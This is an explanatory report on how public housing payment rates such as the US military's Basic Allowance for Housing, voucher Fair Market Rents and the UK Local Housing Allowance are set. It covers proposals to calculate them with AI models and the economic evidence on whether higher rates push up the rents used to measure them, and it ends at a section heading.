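# When an AI-set payment rate shifts the market prices it is supposed to measure

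## How public payment rates are taken from market rents, and the plans to use AI

A housing payment rate is the amount, or the maximum amount, that a public programme pays towards rent in an area. Armed forces make these payments to members who live off base, and welfare systems make them to, or on behalf of, poor households that rent privately. Officials usually base the rate on measured local rents so that it keeps up with the market. But landlords can also see the rate, and if they charge more because their tenants have more to spend, the higher rents are included in the next measurement and raise the next rate.

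Suppose the median two-bedroom flat in a town rents for $1,500. The housing agency uses a machine-learning model to forecast next year's median and pays the forecast amount, $1,550. If the agency had kept paying $1,500, the median would have risen to $1,530. Instead, some landlords raise rents in response to the higher payment, and the median reaches $1,550. The agency compares the forecast with the outcome and finds no error, even though $20 of the new median exists only because the agency paid the forecast. When the agency retrains the model on the new rents, that $20 becomes part of what the model is trained to predict.

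As of December 2026, no government appears to let an AI model set a public payment rate based on market rents. The limited evidence on the feedback loop between rates and rents comes from rates that officials set by conventional methods and from pricing models that private landlords use, with theory connecting the two.

### Three rates and the rents behind them

Most of that evidence concerns two American rates and one British one. The rates differ in which percentile of rents they use (the 40th percentile is the rent that 40 per cent of homes fall below) and in whether a tenant who finds a cheaper home keeps the saving.

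| | Basic Allowance for Housing (BAH) | Fair Market Rent (FMR) and the voucher rent ceiling | Local Housing Allowance (LHA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | US service members outside government housing | Low-income US households with a voucher | Low-income private tenants in the UK |
| Basis | Median rent plus average utilities | Usually the 40th percentile, utilities included | 30th percentile, subject to a national maximum |
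| Normal timetable | Yearly, from 1 January | FMR yearly, from 1 October | Yearly, from 1 April |
| Does the payment depend on the tenant's actual rent? | No | Yes, up to the ceiling | Yes, up to the LHA rate |

BAH is the rate that Congress has considered having AI set. US law ties it to the cost of adequate housing for civilians of comparable income in the same area. Analysts at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, describe the method in the third volume of the Department of Defense's *Report of The Fourteenth Quadrennial Review of Military Compensation* (2025). The department takes the median rent for a given type of home in a suitable neighbourhood, adds average utilities, and sets the allowance slightly lower, so that members notionally pay 5 per cent of their housing costs themselves. It does this every year for 24 paygrades in 300 "military housing areas", which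 are groups of ZIP codes around bases. Members with and without dependents get different rates, making up to 14,400 rates in all.

Nobody surveys rents separately for each rank. As the Department of Defense's *BAH Primer Oct 2013* (2013) explains, a contractor collects rents in spring and summer for six standard types of home, from a one-bedroom apartment to a four-bedroom detached house, and the department assigns certain ranks to each type as "anchor points". The remaining ranks get a figure in between. On the list that the U.S. Navy gives, an E-6 with dependents (a petty officer first class) corresponds to a three-bedroom townhouse and a W-3 (a warrant officer) to a three-bedroom detached house. An E-7, a chief petty officer, falls between them. Suppose the townhouse costs $1,000 a month and the detached house $1,200, and the E-7 rate sits 36 per cent of the way from the first to the second.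 Leaving aside utilities and the member's own share, the rate is then

$1,000 + 0.36 × ($1,200 − $1,000) = $1,072.

Under the formula, a rent increase for one kind of home also raises the allowances of people who live in another kind. If the rent for detached houses rises by a dollar, the E-7 allowance rises by 36 cents, and a one-dollar increase for townhouses adds 64 cents.

Members receive this sum whatever their own home costs. They can spend it all on an expensive place near the base or, as the Department of Defense's *BAH Fact Sheet* notes, commute farther for a larger or less expensive house. Anyone who pays less than the allowance keeps the difference. When the 2026 rates came out, the Air Education and Training Command explained that a member who stays eligible in one location will not see a decrease, even if local housing costs fall. Falling rents therefore lower payments only as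 new members move in, while increases apply to everyone in January.

MilitaryBridge's *DoD Releases 2026 Basic Allowance for Housing Rates* puts total housing allowance payments for 2026 at an estimated $29.9 billion, after an average rate increase of 4.2 per cent. About one million service members receive the allowance, so the average is roughly $2,500 a month each. A 1 per cent error in the general level of the rates would raise or lower spending by about $300 million a year.

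In the American voucher programme, by contrast, the payment rises with the rent up to a limit. Each year the Department of Housing and Urban Development publishes a fair market rent (FMR) for every metropolitan area and rural county. The local housing agency then sets its rent ceiling, officially the "payment standard", normally between 90 and 110 per cent of the FMR. The household contributes roughly 30 per cent of its adjusted income, and the agency pays the rest of the rent up to the ceiling.

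If the ceiling is $1,500 and a family's contribution is $400, the agency pays $1,000 towards a rent of $1,400. If the landlord asks for $1,500 instead, the agency pays $1,100 and the family still pays $400. The family pays more only when the rent exceeds the ceiling. At $1,600, the agency still pays $1,100 and the family pays $500. A voucher holder whose rent is below the ceiling therefore has little financial reason to haggle, whereas a service member keeps every dollar saved on rent. Because of this difference, an estimate of landlords' behaviour in one programme may not apply to the other.

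LHA, the British rate, is also an upper limit, so a tenant whose rent is below the rate gets no more than the rent. The government's guidance for its rent officers, *Exemptions* (2024), sets out the calculation. Rent officers compile a list of rents for each local market area and each of five sizes of home, from a room in shared accommodation to four bedrooms, and take the 30th percentile of each list. If that figure is above a national maximum, the maximum applies instead.

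The list covers rents payable in the twelve months to the end of September. On the last working day of January, officials publish the rates, which take effect on 1 April. The rents used to set a rate are therefore between 6 and 18 months old on its first day and a year older by its last.

Both the percentile and the timetable are political choices. Until the end of March 2011, LHA followed the median rent, and the move to the 30th percentile lowered the rate without any change in the market. Rent officers recalculated the rates monthly until 2012 and have done so yearly since. Ministers can also suspend the link to market rents, as they did by holding the rates at their April 2020 level until April 2024.

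### What a model would do in this process

In machine learning, a model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. A model for setting a housing rate might estimate a home's rent from facts such as the number of bedrooms, the ZIP code and recent local wages. Training means adjusting the numbers until the estimates come close to a large set of known answers, called the training target. Here, the target would be the rents that people paid or that landlords advertised.

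The loss is the penalty for an error in a prediction. If a home rents for $1,500 and the model predicts $1,450, the loss might be the gap, 50, or the gap squared, 2,500. The objective is the quantity that training tries to minimise, usually the average loss over all the homes, sometimes with extra terms added, such as a penalty for sharp jumps from year to year.

The choice of loss changes the figure a model gives. Suppose it must give one figure for three flats that rent for $1,000, $1,100 and $1,800. If the loss is the absolute gap between the figure and each rent, the best figure is the median, $1,100. If the loss is the squared gap, the best figure is the mean, $1,300. A programme that wants the 40th percentile can get it by making each dollar of overestimate count one and a half times as much as a dollar of underestimate.

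Retraining means fitting the model again on newer data. The present BAH system already does something similar by hand, since a contractor collects new rents every year and the department computes new rates from them. The loop therefore does not need AI, but AI could speed it up. A model that took in new listings every month could go round the loop twelve times a year instead of once, though only if the department also changed the payments every month.

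### The proposals to calculate BAH with AI

Congress has required a study of AI for BAH but has not required its use, and the rates members receive still come from the survey.

Complaints about delay explain much of the interest in AI. According to CNA, BAH tracks housing costs well over the long run, but a built-in lag of about 6 to 18 months left it behind when rents jumped after 2020. By July 2022, the property company Zillow's rent index for San Diego was 33 per cent above its January 2020 level, while the allowance there for an E-5 with dependents had risen 0.7 per cent. Still, CNA did not think the department could just pay the Zillow figure, because commercial indices do not match the military's housing types or exclude neighbourhoods it considers unsuitable.

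CNA found that the average BAH exceeded what comparable civilians spent on rent and utilities by 13 to 60 per cent for every rank and family status but one, so its evidence does not show that the allowance is generally too low. Volatility was a more convincing explanation for the discontent. In more than half of the housing areas, the yearly changes for different paygrades differed by more than 10 percentage points, so one rank could get a large increase while the rate for new arrivals of another rank in the same town was cut.

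In September 2022 the department temporarily raised BAH in 28 areas after unusually large increases in rents. That autumn a group of fellows at the Air Force's joint AI programme with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on the problem for their final project. They were serving members and civilian staff, few of them AI specialists, and they had about two months. The DAF AI Accelerator's *Phantom Fellowship Program Culminates in BAH Optimization Project* (2023) describes three teams. The first built a prototype to monitor supply and demand in real time, which the existing process does not take into account. The second tried to reproduce BAH from public census and consumer-price data alone, to replace or supplement the existing seven-month data collection. The third gathered rental listings from websites to check the official rates when rents in a market suddenly spike. The fellows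 presented their work to the Pentagon's compensation officials in December 2022. One of those officials, the economist Kevin Scott, praised the concepts as something to build on, but there is no sign that the department used any of them.

Congress also considered using an algorithm to calculate BAH. In the defence act for 2023, it asked the department, among other questions about the allowance, whether to hire an outside body to develop an "enterprise-grade, objective, and data-driven algorithm". In August 2023 Don Bacon, a Republican congressman from Nebraska, introduced the Basic Allowance for Housing Calculation Improvement Act. The bill would have required the department to seek a contractor, by the end of September 2024, to calculate the monthly rates for at least 15 housing areas with "industry standard machine learning and artificial intelligence algorithms", according to DefenseScoop's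 *House bill would require Pentagon to try commercial algorithms to calculate BAH* (2023). The three-page bill gave few details of how the pilot would run, and it did not become law.

In January 2025, CNA answered the earlier question with a guarded yes. It wrote that a commercially developed algorithm might be useful, though it did not know how much predictive power such models have. Its first condition was that the tool must estimate prices for the government's housing standards and not generate its own. Its second was that, even after a successful trial, officials should keep checking that the tool performs as well on new data and "is not trending in an unexplained direction". CNA did not single out the loop as a cause of such a trend, but rents that rise because the allowance rose would be an obvious candidate. Such increases would also be hard to catch with the accuracy check alone,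 as the invented town shows.

The president signed the defence act for 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Section 624, the text of which is in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 624*, requires the Secretary of Defense to seek an agreement with an outside body, by 30 September 2026, for a study of at least 15 housing areas. The researchers must assess whether BAH is adequate in those areas, review the current methods for calculating it, and propose more efficient and accurate ones where appropriate. They must also judge whether using machine learning and AI in the calculation is "feasible and advisable", and include them in the proposed methods only if it is.

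Throughout the study, members in the selected areas keep receiving BAH at the existing statutory rates. This is a sensible safeguard against a bad experimental formula, but it also means the study cannot observe the feedback loop between rates and rents under a new method. The researchers can compare a proposed rate with the rents in an area, but no tenant will have received that rate and no landlord will have responded to it. A model could do very well in such a test and still move rents once the department began paying the rates it produced.

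It is unclear whether the department met the September deadline. No announcement of a signed agreement has come to light, and the department was only required to seek one. CNA's *An Evaluation of Basic Allowance for Housing Adequacy Standards* reports 50,255 completed responses to a survey of BAH recipients about their housing and costs, but that survey ran from April to June 2025, before section 624 became law. If an agreement was in place on the last permitted day, the researchers would have until September 2029 to finish. The Secretary would then have 120 days, until the end of January 2030, to report to Congress with any recommendations for legislation. Section 624 does not bring an AI-set rate into use at that point.

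The bills for the 2027 defence act do not appear to speed this up. In the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the personnel subcommittee's text has only two provisions under allowances, and neither changes how BAH is calculated. One concerns the shipping of breast milk. The other would stop officials from counting BAH as income when they decide who qualifies for the basic needs allowance, a supplement for low-income military families. *Senate NDAA Markup Complete*, a comparison of the House and Senate bills by the Military Officers Association of America, also mentions no change to the calculation.

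The House passed its 2027 defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A week earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate on its own version had failed by 50 to 46 (MyMilitaryBenefits, 2026, *House Passes 2027 NDAA*). No text agreed between the two chambers has appeared since, so a provision on BAH could still be added. A late agreement would not be unusual, since negotiators released the previous year's compromise only on 8 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

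## What landlords do when a voucher's rent ceiling rises

Most of what economists know about landlords' responses to a payment rate comes from American housing vouchers. Officials have changed the rent ceilings several times for reasons that had little to do with local rental markets, which lets researchers separate the effect of the ceiling from the effect of the market. Conventional formulas set all of those ceilings, so the estimates apply to an AI-set ceiling only if people react to the amount and not to how the government arrived at it.

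A higher ceiling can raise rents in two ways. First, landlords can charge voucher holders more. Suppose a voucher holder's rent is at the ceiling of $1,500, and the ceiling rises to $1,600. The landlord can then ask for $100 more, and the agency pays all of it. The rent of a neighbour without a voucher need not change.

A higher ceiling can also raise rents by increasing demand. Families whose vouchers now cover more expensive homes start looking for them and compete with tenants who have no voucher. Unless owners build or convert more homes of that kind, rents rise for everyone in that part of the market.

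Collinson and Ganong's *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?* (2018) describes the Fair Market Rent (FMR) as a percentile of the rents that tenants without vouchers pay. If the government's data do leave out voucher homes, overcharging voucher tenants costs taxpayers money but does not raise the next FMR, which would rise only if other tenants' rents did.

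### How a market divides a subsidy

The standard textbook formula covers the demand channel. Suppose the government gives every renter the same monthly sum towards rent. Renters can afford more housing, so rents go up, and some of the money ends up with landlords. Their share is

landlords' share = demand elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

The supply elasticity is the percentage by which the amount of rental housing grows when rents rise by 1 per cent. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which the amount of housing tenants want shrinks when the rent they pay out of pocket rises by 1 per cent. Tenants keep the part of the subsidy that landlords do not capture through higher rents.

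Housing supply responds to rents much more in some cities than in others. Eriksen and Ross's *Housing Vouchers and the Price of Rental Housing* (2015) uses estimates of the supply elasticity that run from 0.60 in Miami to 5.45 in Wichita, Kansas, with an average of 1.75. If the demand elasticity is 0.7 everywhere, Miami landlords would get 0.7 ÷ (0.60 + 0.7) of a subsidy, or about $54 of every $100 a month. Landlords would get $29 in a city with the average elasticity and $11 in Wichita. These are effects over a few years. In the first months there is almost no new housing, so the supply elasticity is close to zero and landlords get nearly the whole subsidy.

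Vouchers go to a small minority of renters, so the effect on overall rents is much smaller. If only 6 per cent of renters got the $100, and they were otherwise like everyone else, rents in Miami would rise by about $3 rather than $54. The other 94 per cent would also pay that $3, without any subsidy.

The formula is little help in analyzing how landlords charge voucher tenants more, because it assumes a fixed payment, under which a tenant who accepts a higher rent loses money. Below the ceiling, a voucher payment rises with the rent. How much more landlords can charge as a result depends on how tenants search and what rents the housing agency will approve, and economists have had to measure it.

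### What landlords charged voucher tenants

Collinson and Ganong's main evidence comes from a correction the housing department made to FMRs in 2005. Between censuses, the department had updated FMRs with consumer-price data for 26 large metropolitan areas and telephone surveys for ten regions. These updates predicted local rents slightly worse than a single national trend would have. When the department incorporated the results of the 2000 census, it corrected about ten years of accumulated error at once. The FMR for a two-bedroom home rose by 22 per cent in Rhode Island and fell by 11 per cent in Greater Boston. Across the country, the quarter of FMRs with the largest upward revisions rose by 24 per cent on average, while the bottom quarter fell by 7 per cent.

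Much of the change in rent ceilings corrected old mistakes, so it should have had little to do with where rents were heading next. Collinson and Ganong followed voucher rents until 2010 in 12,333 combinations of county and number of bedrooms. Each extra dollar on the rent ceiling raised the average voucher rent by $0.46, but raised home and neighbourhood quality, valued at what such features normally add to rent, by only $0.05. Voucher holders did not end up in noticeably less poor neighbourhoods.

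Local agencies have some freedom in setting the ceiling, and they passed on only part of the increase in the FMR. A 10 per cent increase in the FMR had raised ceilings by about 5.8 per cent by 2010, and it raised voucher rents by about 2.7 per cent. The paper reports these percentage effects in dollars, so the effect on the ceiling appears as $0.58 for each extra dollar of FMR.

Only part of the $0.46 comes from landlords raising the rent on the same home. At 800,000 addresses that voucher tenants occupied throughout, rent rose by $0.15 for each dollar added to the ceiling. *Incidence and Price Discrimination* (Collinson and Ganong, 2013), an earlier version of the study they revised in 2016, splits this increase by whether the tenant changed. Rent rose by $0.09 where the same tenant stayed and by $0.20 where a new voucher tenant replaced an old one.

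Several things could explain the gap between these figures and $0.46. Agencies may find it easier to refuse an increase when they know a home's previous rent. Landlords often raise rents less for tenants who renew. Voucher holders may have moved to homes that were better in ways the data missed, since the quality measure for 2005 covered little more than the building's age and type, the number of bedrooms and the local rent level. Or they may have moved to overpriced homes. A tenant who does not pay the extra rent has no reason to avoid such a home, so a higher ceiling can raise the average voucher rent even if no landlord changes a price.

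A voucher holder who moves from a $1,400 home to one that already cost $1,500 raises the programme's bill by $100 but does not change market rents, so the move does not feed the loop between the ceiling and the market. The same-address estimates are therefore a better guide to how much landlords raise rents, though they miss any increase made when a landlord first accepts a voucher.

In 2001 the housing department decided to raise FMRs from the 40th to the 50th percentile in 39 metropolitan areas. Ceilings rose by 11 per cent on average. This change allows a check with much better data on quality, because the department was then surveying about 100,000 voucher households a year about problems such as mould, broken heating and cockroaches. Using 26 of the survey's questions on housing conditions, Collinson and Ganong estimated that each extra dollar on the ceiling raised rents by $0.47 and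 quality by $0.04.

The agreement between the two studies supports the finding on rents more strongly than the finding on quality. The margin of error on the $0.04 is roughly $0.18 either way, so better housing could account for almost half of the increase in rent. In *Does HUD Overpay for Voucher Units, and Will SAFMRs Reduce the Overpayment?*, a 2019 article in the housing department's journal, *Cityscape*, the economist Edgar Olsen also points out that the survey covered only about three years and mostly tenants who had not moved. Few people would move just for a slightly higher ceiling, and the benefits might have appeared later, as tenants moved for other reasons.

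Collinson and Ganong still think the most likely explanation is price discrimination, meaning that landlords charge voucher tenants more because they can. If landlords had renovated on a large scale, some of the work should have shown up in such a detailed survey. They also found similar rent increases among tenants who were unlikely to be paying the last dollar themselves, so the government was bearing the cost. This is good evidence that landlords captured part of the increase, but $0.46 is probably nearer the top of the range than the middle.

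### Whether voucher homes are overpriced

Only about 12 per cent of voucher homes rent for exactly the ceiling, though one might expect all of them to if landlords can charge that much without losing the tenant. According to Olsen, some 52 per cent rent for less and 36 per cent for more.

Part of the reason is that a voucher holder with a $1,500 ceiling has no reason to resist paying $1,500 for a shabby flat worth $1,000, but does have a reason to look for a much better flat at $1,490, which costs the tenant nothing extra. Someone who searches well might even find a flat within the ceiling that would normally rent for $1,600. Olsen therefore expects the government to pay more than market rent for the worst voucher homes and less than market rent for the best.

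The studies he reviews mostly fit that pattern, though they disagree about the average.

| Data from | Voucher-type households studied | Rent compared with similar unsubsidised homes |
|---|---|---|
| 1979, 16 metropolitan areas | 276 | 4 to 5 per cent higher |
| 1985–87, 10 urban housing agencies | About 100 per agency | 4 per cent lower |
| 2000, 107 housing agencies | 752 | 10 per cent lower |
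| 2010, Milwaukee County | 57 | 7 to 10 per cent higher |

The 1985–87 study found that the government paid 15 per cent too much for the cheapest homes and 17 per cent too little for the most expensive. That study and the 1979 one covered rent certificates, a forerunner of today's vouchers. Certificate holders could not choose a home with a rent above the ceiling. The 2000 study covered both certificates and vouchers. Only the Milwaukee study, by the sociologists Matthew Desmond and Kristin Perkins, deals entirely with the present programme.

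Desmond and Perkins had excellent information on homes, neighbourhoods and tenants, and estimated that Milwaukee landlords got $51 to $68 a month more from voucher holders than from ordinary renters. Olsen's most damaging criticism is that the ordinary renters may have included tenants of privately owned subsidised projects. These projects housed about twice as many households in the county as vouchers did, so a random sample with 57 voucher holders should have contained about 114 project tenants. Desmond and Perkins identified four. If most of the others were counted as ordinary renters, their low rents made voucher homes look more expensive. Olsen treats the Milwaukee figure as an upper bound, which seems right, and 57 households in one county could not establish a national overcharge.

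Voucher homes, then, are not clearly overpriced on average. This is consistent with the evidence from 2001 and 2005, which concerns how rents respond to a change in the ceiling. The loop depends on that response, not on the level of rents. For example, voucher homes could rent for 5 per cent less than similar homes before the ceiling rises and match them afterwards. The higher ceiling would have raised rents, even though voucher homes never rented for more than similar homes.

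### The rent reasonableness check

Before a tenant signs a lease, and again before a landlord raises the rent, the housing agency must decide whether the rent is reasonable compared with unsubsidised homes nearby. Landlords therefore cannot charge any rent they choose up to the ceiling.

Agencies decide how much rent to offer in different ways. One housing official told Collinson and Ganong that the agency entered a home's size, age and number of bedrooms into a website with more than 20,000 local listings. The site returned the three most similar homes, and the agency offered the median of their rents. If those rents were $1,250, $1,300 and $1,450, the offer would be $1,300, even with a ceiling of $1,500. A landlord who wanted more could negotiate. Another agency would pay more than the rents of comparable listings only if the landlord produced three current leases with unsubsidised tenants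 in the same building.

Agencies have good reason to take the check seriously, since lower rents let them help more families from a fixed budget. Federal audits have consistently found high compliance, although an agency can follow the procedure and still pick poor comparisons. The 10 per cent discount in 2000 is better evidence, because the housing department commissioned that study to test the check and the researchers used professional appraisers to estimate market rents. The small increases for tenants who stayed at the same address also suggest that the check holds rents down once an agency has a previous rent to compare with.

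Checking a rent against comparable listings seems to work less well for a home that is new to the programme. Three listings can support a wide range of rents, and a landlord who knows the ceiling can aim for the top of that range. Collinson and Ganong found that voucher rents rise by only about a third of a dollar for each dollar of estimated quality. Agencies pay less for worse homes, but apparently the difference is too small. Some of that shortfall may reflect errors in the quality estimate.

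Even a perfect check would not stop a higher ceiling from raising rents by increasing demand. The check compares voucher rents with other rents, so if the higher ceiling pushes up rents across the neighbourhood, comparable rents rise too and the agency will approve the increase.

### What happens to everyone else's rent

Collinson and Ganong found no significant link between the 2005 changes in FMRs and rents for tenants without vouchers. They had not expected one, because vouchers accounted for about 6 per cent of the rental market. In the earlier version of their paper, they calculated that even a 30 per cent rise in voucher rents would raise the average rent in a neighbourhood by just 1.8 per cent. A higher ceiling also does not necessarily increase overall demand by much. Agencies normally have a fixed budget that does not grow with the FMR, so when they pay more per voucher they can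 fund fewer of them.

The evidence that higher FMRs leave unsubsidised rents unchanged is not conclusive. Unsubsidised rents are hard to measure by place and year, which is why the FMRs were so inaccurate. One comparison in Collinson and Ganong's appendix shows these rents falling where FMRs rose. They attribute this to errors in the census figures, which would produce such a pattern mechanically. Their strongest test covers 2005 to 2009 in counties with more than 100,000 people and gives a coefficient of 0.02, which is close to zero but imprecisely estimated.

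A number that small could still matter. Suppose it means that a 1 per cent increase in the FMR raises other tenants' rents by 0.02 per cent. Other tenants make up 94 per cent of the market, so this would add about 0.019 per cent to the average rent. Voucher rents rise by about 0.27 per cent, but voucher tenants make up only 6 per cent of the market, so this adds about 0.016 per cent. A spillover too small for the study to distinguish from zero would therefore add more to the average rent than the measured effect on voucher tenants does, and it would be the only effect in data that excluded voucher homes.

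Both contributions are tiny, and on these figures the national feedback loop through the FMR is very weak. But the study cannot rule out a spillover several times as large, particularly in places with many vouchers and little new building.

Other researchers have studied the effect of issuing more vouchers, which tests the demand channel more directly than raising the ceiling does. Susin (1999), in *Rent Vouchers and the Price of Low-Income Housing*, estimated that vouchers had raised rents for low-income households by an average of 16 per cent in the 90 largest metropolitan areas. He also estimated that poor families without vouchers paid an extra $8.2 billion in rent, more than the $5.8 billion that voucher holders received.

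Eriksen and Ross found no overall effect on rents. The two studies disagree largely because they made different comparisons. Susin tested whether rents in the poorest third of each metropolitan area's neighbourhoods rose more between 1974, when the programme began, and 1993 in the areas that ended up with more vouchers per poor household. Over nineteen years, many other things can raise rents in the same places that receive vouchers. Olsen has also objected that the quality of homes in the poorest third changed considerably over the period, so Susin may have counted improvements in housing as increases in its price.

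Eriksen and Ross avoided both problems by following 8,388 individual homes in 134 metropolitan areas between 1997 and 2003, when Congress funded an unusually large number of new vouchers. The number of vouchers rose by 18 per cent on average, but the increase varied widely between cities, and none of the city characteristics they tested predicted its size. The size of the increase also did not predict earlier rents, as it might have if the vouchers had gone to places where rents were already changing.

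Eriksen and Ross estimate that a 10 per cent increase in vouchers changed the monthly rent of homes that voucher holders could realistically rent by between a fall of $1.12 and a rise of $2.81. If Susin were right about the programme as a whole, and the effect were proportional, an 18 per cent expansion should have raised low-income rents by nearly 3 per cent. The top of Eriksen and Ross's range implies a rise of about 0.7 per cent for the same expansion. Their design is much more convincing, although it covers only the first year or two after the expansion.

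But their average combines rent increases for some homes with decreases for others. Where a home's rent had been within 20 per cent of the FMR, a 10 per cent increase in vouchers raised it by 0.39 per cent. Where the rent had been less than 80 per cent of the FMR, it fell by 0.95 per cent. New voucher holders seem to have left the cheapest homes and competed for those the programme would pay for in full. Rents therefore rose near the 40th percentile, where officials usually set the FMR. An average that shows no effect could miss a change in the part of the market that matters most for the next rate.

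Supply also mattered, as the textbook formula predicts. In cities with a supply elasticity below 1, a 10 per cent increase in vouchers raised rents near the FMR by 2.3 per cent, or about $18 a month. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, which looks too large. If vouchers make up roughly 6 per cent of the market, a 10 per cent increase adds vouchers for about 0.6 per cent of homes, and many of the recipients were already renting somewhere. The estimate makes sense only if recipients were concentrated in a narrow part of the market, or if these cities differed in some other way that Eriksen and Ross could not measure, a possibility they acknowledge.

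A 1970s experiment found no difference in market rents after the government offered help to every eligible household in the Midwestern cities of Green Bay and South Bend. Its payments did not depend on what recipients spent on rent, so it was closer to a cash allowance than to a modern voucher.

### Ceilings set by ZIP code

The studies so far mostly concern ceilings that were the same across a whole metropolitan area. In 2011, after a court settlement, the housing department gave each ZIP code in the Dallas area its own FMR. It multiplied the area-wide FMR by the ratio of the ZIP code's median rent to the area's median rent. If the area-wide FMR is $1,000 and a ZIP code's median rent is 20 per cent above the area's, its FMR is $1,200.

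Ceilings rose by up to 30 per cent in expensive places and fell by up to 20 per cent in cheap ones. Collinson and Ganong found that voucher rents rose or fell with them, by $0.57 for each dollar change in the ceiling. Some of this change came from voucher holders living in different buildings, whose estimated quality changed by $0.19 per dollar. The fall in rents matters for any automatic system because a mistakenly low ceiling may lower voucher rents towards it, just as a high one raises them.

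Unlike the general increases, the Dallas reform got families into better neighbourhoods. Collinson and Ganong compared Dallas with nearby Fort Worth, which kept a single ceiling, using an index of poverty, unemployment, school test scores, violent crime and the share of children living with single mothers. Voucher holders who moved went to neighbourhoods that were 0.23 standard deviations better (a standard deviation measures how widely neighbourhoods in the area differ). Across all voucher holders, including the 54 per cent who stayed put, the gain was 0.10. Of the measures in the index, violent crime improved most. Some families also received counselling about where to move, which could account for about a fifth of the effect.

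The government paid no more on average. Most voucher holders had been living in cheap ZIP codes, and the savings there covered the added cost of vouchers for those who moved to more expensive ones. Unlike a general increase, which had given people more to spend wherever they lived, the Dallas reform made the extra money available only in the better areas.

The department required this approach in 24 metropolitan areas by 2018 and in another 41 from January 2025. Park (2025), in the unfinished draft *Housing Vouchers and Neighborhood Effects*, finds that federal spending per voucher fell where agencies adopted it. Lower ceilings in cheap areas reduced overcharging there, and tenants who moved to expensive areas earned more and so contributed more towards their rent. The savings may not last. In Dallas, spending fell for the first six years but then rose substantially, as the share of voucher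 holders in high-rent neighbourhoods rose from 29 per cent in 2017 to 43 per cent in 2022.

Park also reports, partly from earlier work, that the change affected people without vouchers. As voucher holders moved, market rents fell in the cheaper neighbourhoods they left and rose in the more expensive ones they entered. If that holds up, it is the clearest sign that a ceiling can change the rents officials use to calculate it. A ZIP code's ceiling depends on its own median rent relative to the rest of the area, so if an influx of voucher holders raises that median, the next ceiling will rise too, though the average for the whole metropolitan area might barely change.

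## What happens to rents when a housing allowance changes

Collinson and Ganong's estimate that rents rise by $0.46 for each extra dollar on the voucher ceiling is a poor guide to BAH, because service members, unlike most voucher holders, pay for a rent increase themselves. Only one study appears to have measured BAH's effect on rents directly, and it is more than twenty years old. For other housing allowances, economists in Europe and New Zealand have estimated that higher rents absorb anywhere from almost none to more than three-quarters of the extra money.

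### Who pays the last dollar of rent

Suppose a sergeant receives a housing allowance of $2,500 a month, rents a house for $2,400 including utilities, and keeps the other $100. The allowance then rises to $2,600, and the landlord asks for $2,500. Agreeing would cost the sergeant $100 a month, so the sergeant has a reason to look for an equally good house at the old price. The landlord can get the increase only if other landlords are charging more too, or if moving is too much trouble.

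The Overseas Housing Allowance, which US service members get when they rent privately abroad, works more like a voucher, covering the member's actual rent up to a limit. If the limit is $2,600 and the rent goes from $2,400 to $2,500, the government pays the extra $100 and the member has no financial reason to object. In its 2025 work for the Department of Defense, CNA repeated an earlier judgement that this allowance is much more likely than the Basic Allowance for Housing to affect rents. The reasoning is sound, but CNA cited no measurement of the difference.

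Even under BAH, some tenants have nothing to gain from bargaining. Private companies own and run nearly all the family housing on American bases. According to *Military Housing* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, the rent for these homes typically equals the service member's allowance, which goes straight to the company. A one-dollar rise in the allowance therefore raises the rent by a dollar.

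A member who rents in town can keep part of an increase, so a higher allowance is a reason to leave the base. In a 2018 study for the Navy, which CNA describes in the Department of Defense review, Ackerman and Yellin found that more members chose civilian housing when BAH rose relative to other measures of housing costs, and more chose the privatised homes when it fell. A higher rate can therefore bring more tenants into the local market, which pushes up rents even if landlords don't look up the allowance.

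Members have good reason to bargain over rent once they are in town, but they do not always have time. The military moves them often, and someone who has to find a home within a few weeks of arriving may take the first decent one. However, landlords cannot tell from the rate what a particular member will pay. CNA reported in 2026 that 84 per cent of the recipients it surveyed were not living in the type of home on which their allowance was based. Nearly half were spending at least 5 per cent more than they received. For them, an increase would first cover rent they were already paying.

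### The one direct study

In a review for the Department of Defense, CNA doubted that landlords raise rents in response to BAH. It argued that landlords are unlikely to have enough power to set rents in a particular market and that service members have an incentive to bargain. This is a fair answer to the idea that landlords charge whatever the allowance will cover, but it does not address demand, which can push up rents even where landlords compete hard.

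CNA knew of only one study of market rents, its own *Does Increasing the Military Housing Allowances Affect Rental Markets?* (Boning, 2002). Boning studied Oahu, the Hawaiian island that includes Honolulu, and Clarksville, Tennessee, near the Army's Fort Campbell. The comparison is useful because land is scarce on Oahu, while the housing supply near Fort Campbell had grown significantly in the previous decade.

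Boning assessed the effect indirectly by considering how much landlords competed, how easily the housing supply could grow, and how much of an extra dollar of income households usually spend on rent. Boning also estimated it directly by comparing parts of each housing area where many service members lived with parts where few did. If landlords were capturing BAH increases, rents should have risen faster in the military neighbourhoods, but Boning found little effect.

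That is evidence against large, concentrated rent increases near the bases, at least in those two places at that time. The method is less good at detecting an increase that spreads. If civilians outbid near a base find housing elsewhere on the island, rents rise there too, and the difference between the two kinds of neighbourhood understates the effect.

A rough calculation gives an idea of what the method might miss. In the simple market model behind the textbook formula for subsidies,

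percentage change in rents = percentage change in demand ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

Suppose the allowance rises by $200, and service members who were paying $3,000 a month spend $60 of it on better housing and keep the rest. Their demand for housing rises by 2 per cent. Service members live in about 14 per cent of Oahu's occupied private rentals, according to a December 2024 Pentagon report to Congress excerpted in Hawai'i Free Press' *Military Personnel 14% of Oahu Rental Market* (2025), so total demand rises by 0.28 per cent. With the supply elasticity estimated for Miami, 0.60, and a demand elasticity of 0.7, rents rise by 0.28 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.22 per cent. That is roughly $6 on a $3,000 home, or 3 cents for each extra dollar of allowance.

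In a part of the market where half the tenants are service members, the same calculation gives $23, or 12 cents per dollar, so the effect near a base could be several times the island average. The $60 is invented, and a larger figure would raise both results proportionally. But as long as members keep most of an increase and make up a minority of tenants, the demand channel alone cannot produce an effect close to the voucher estimate.

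### More service members or more money for each

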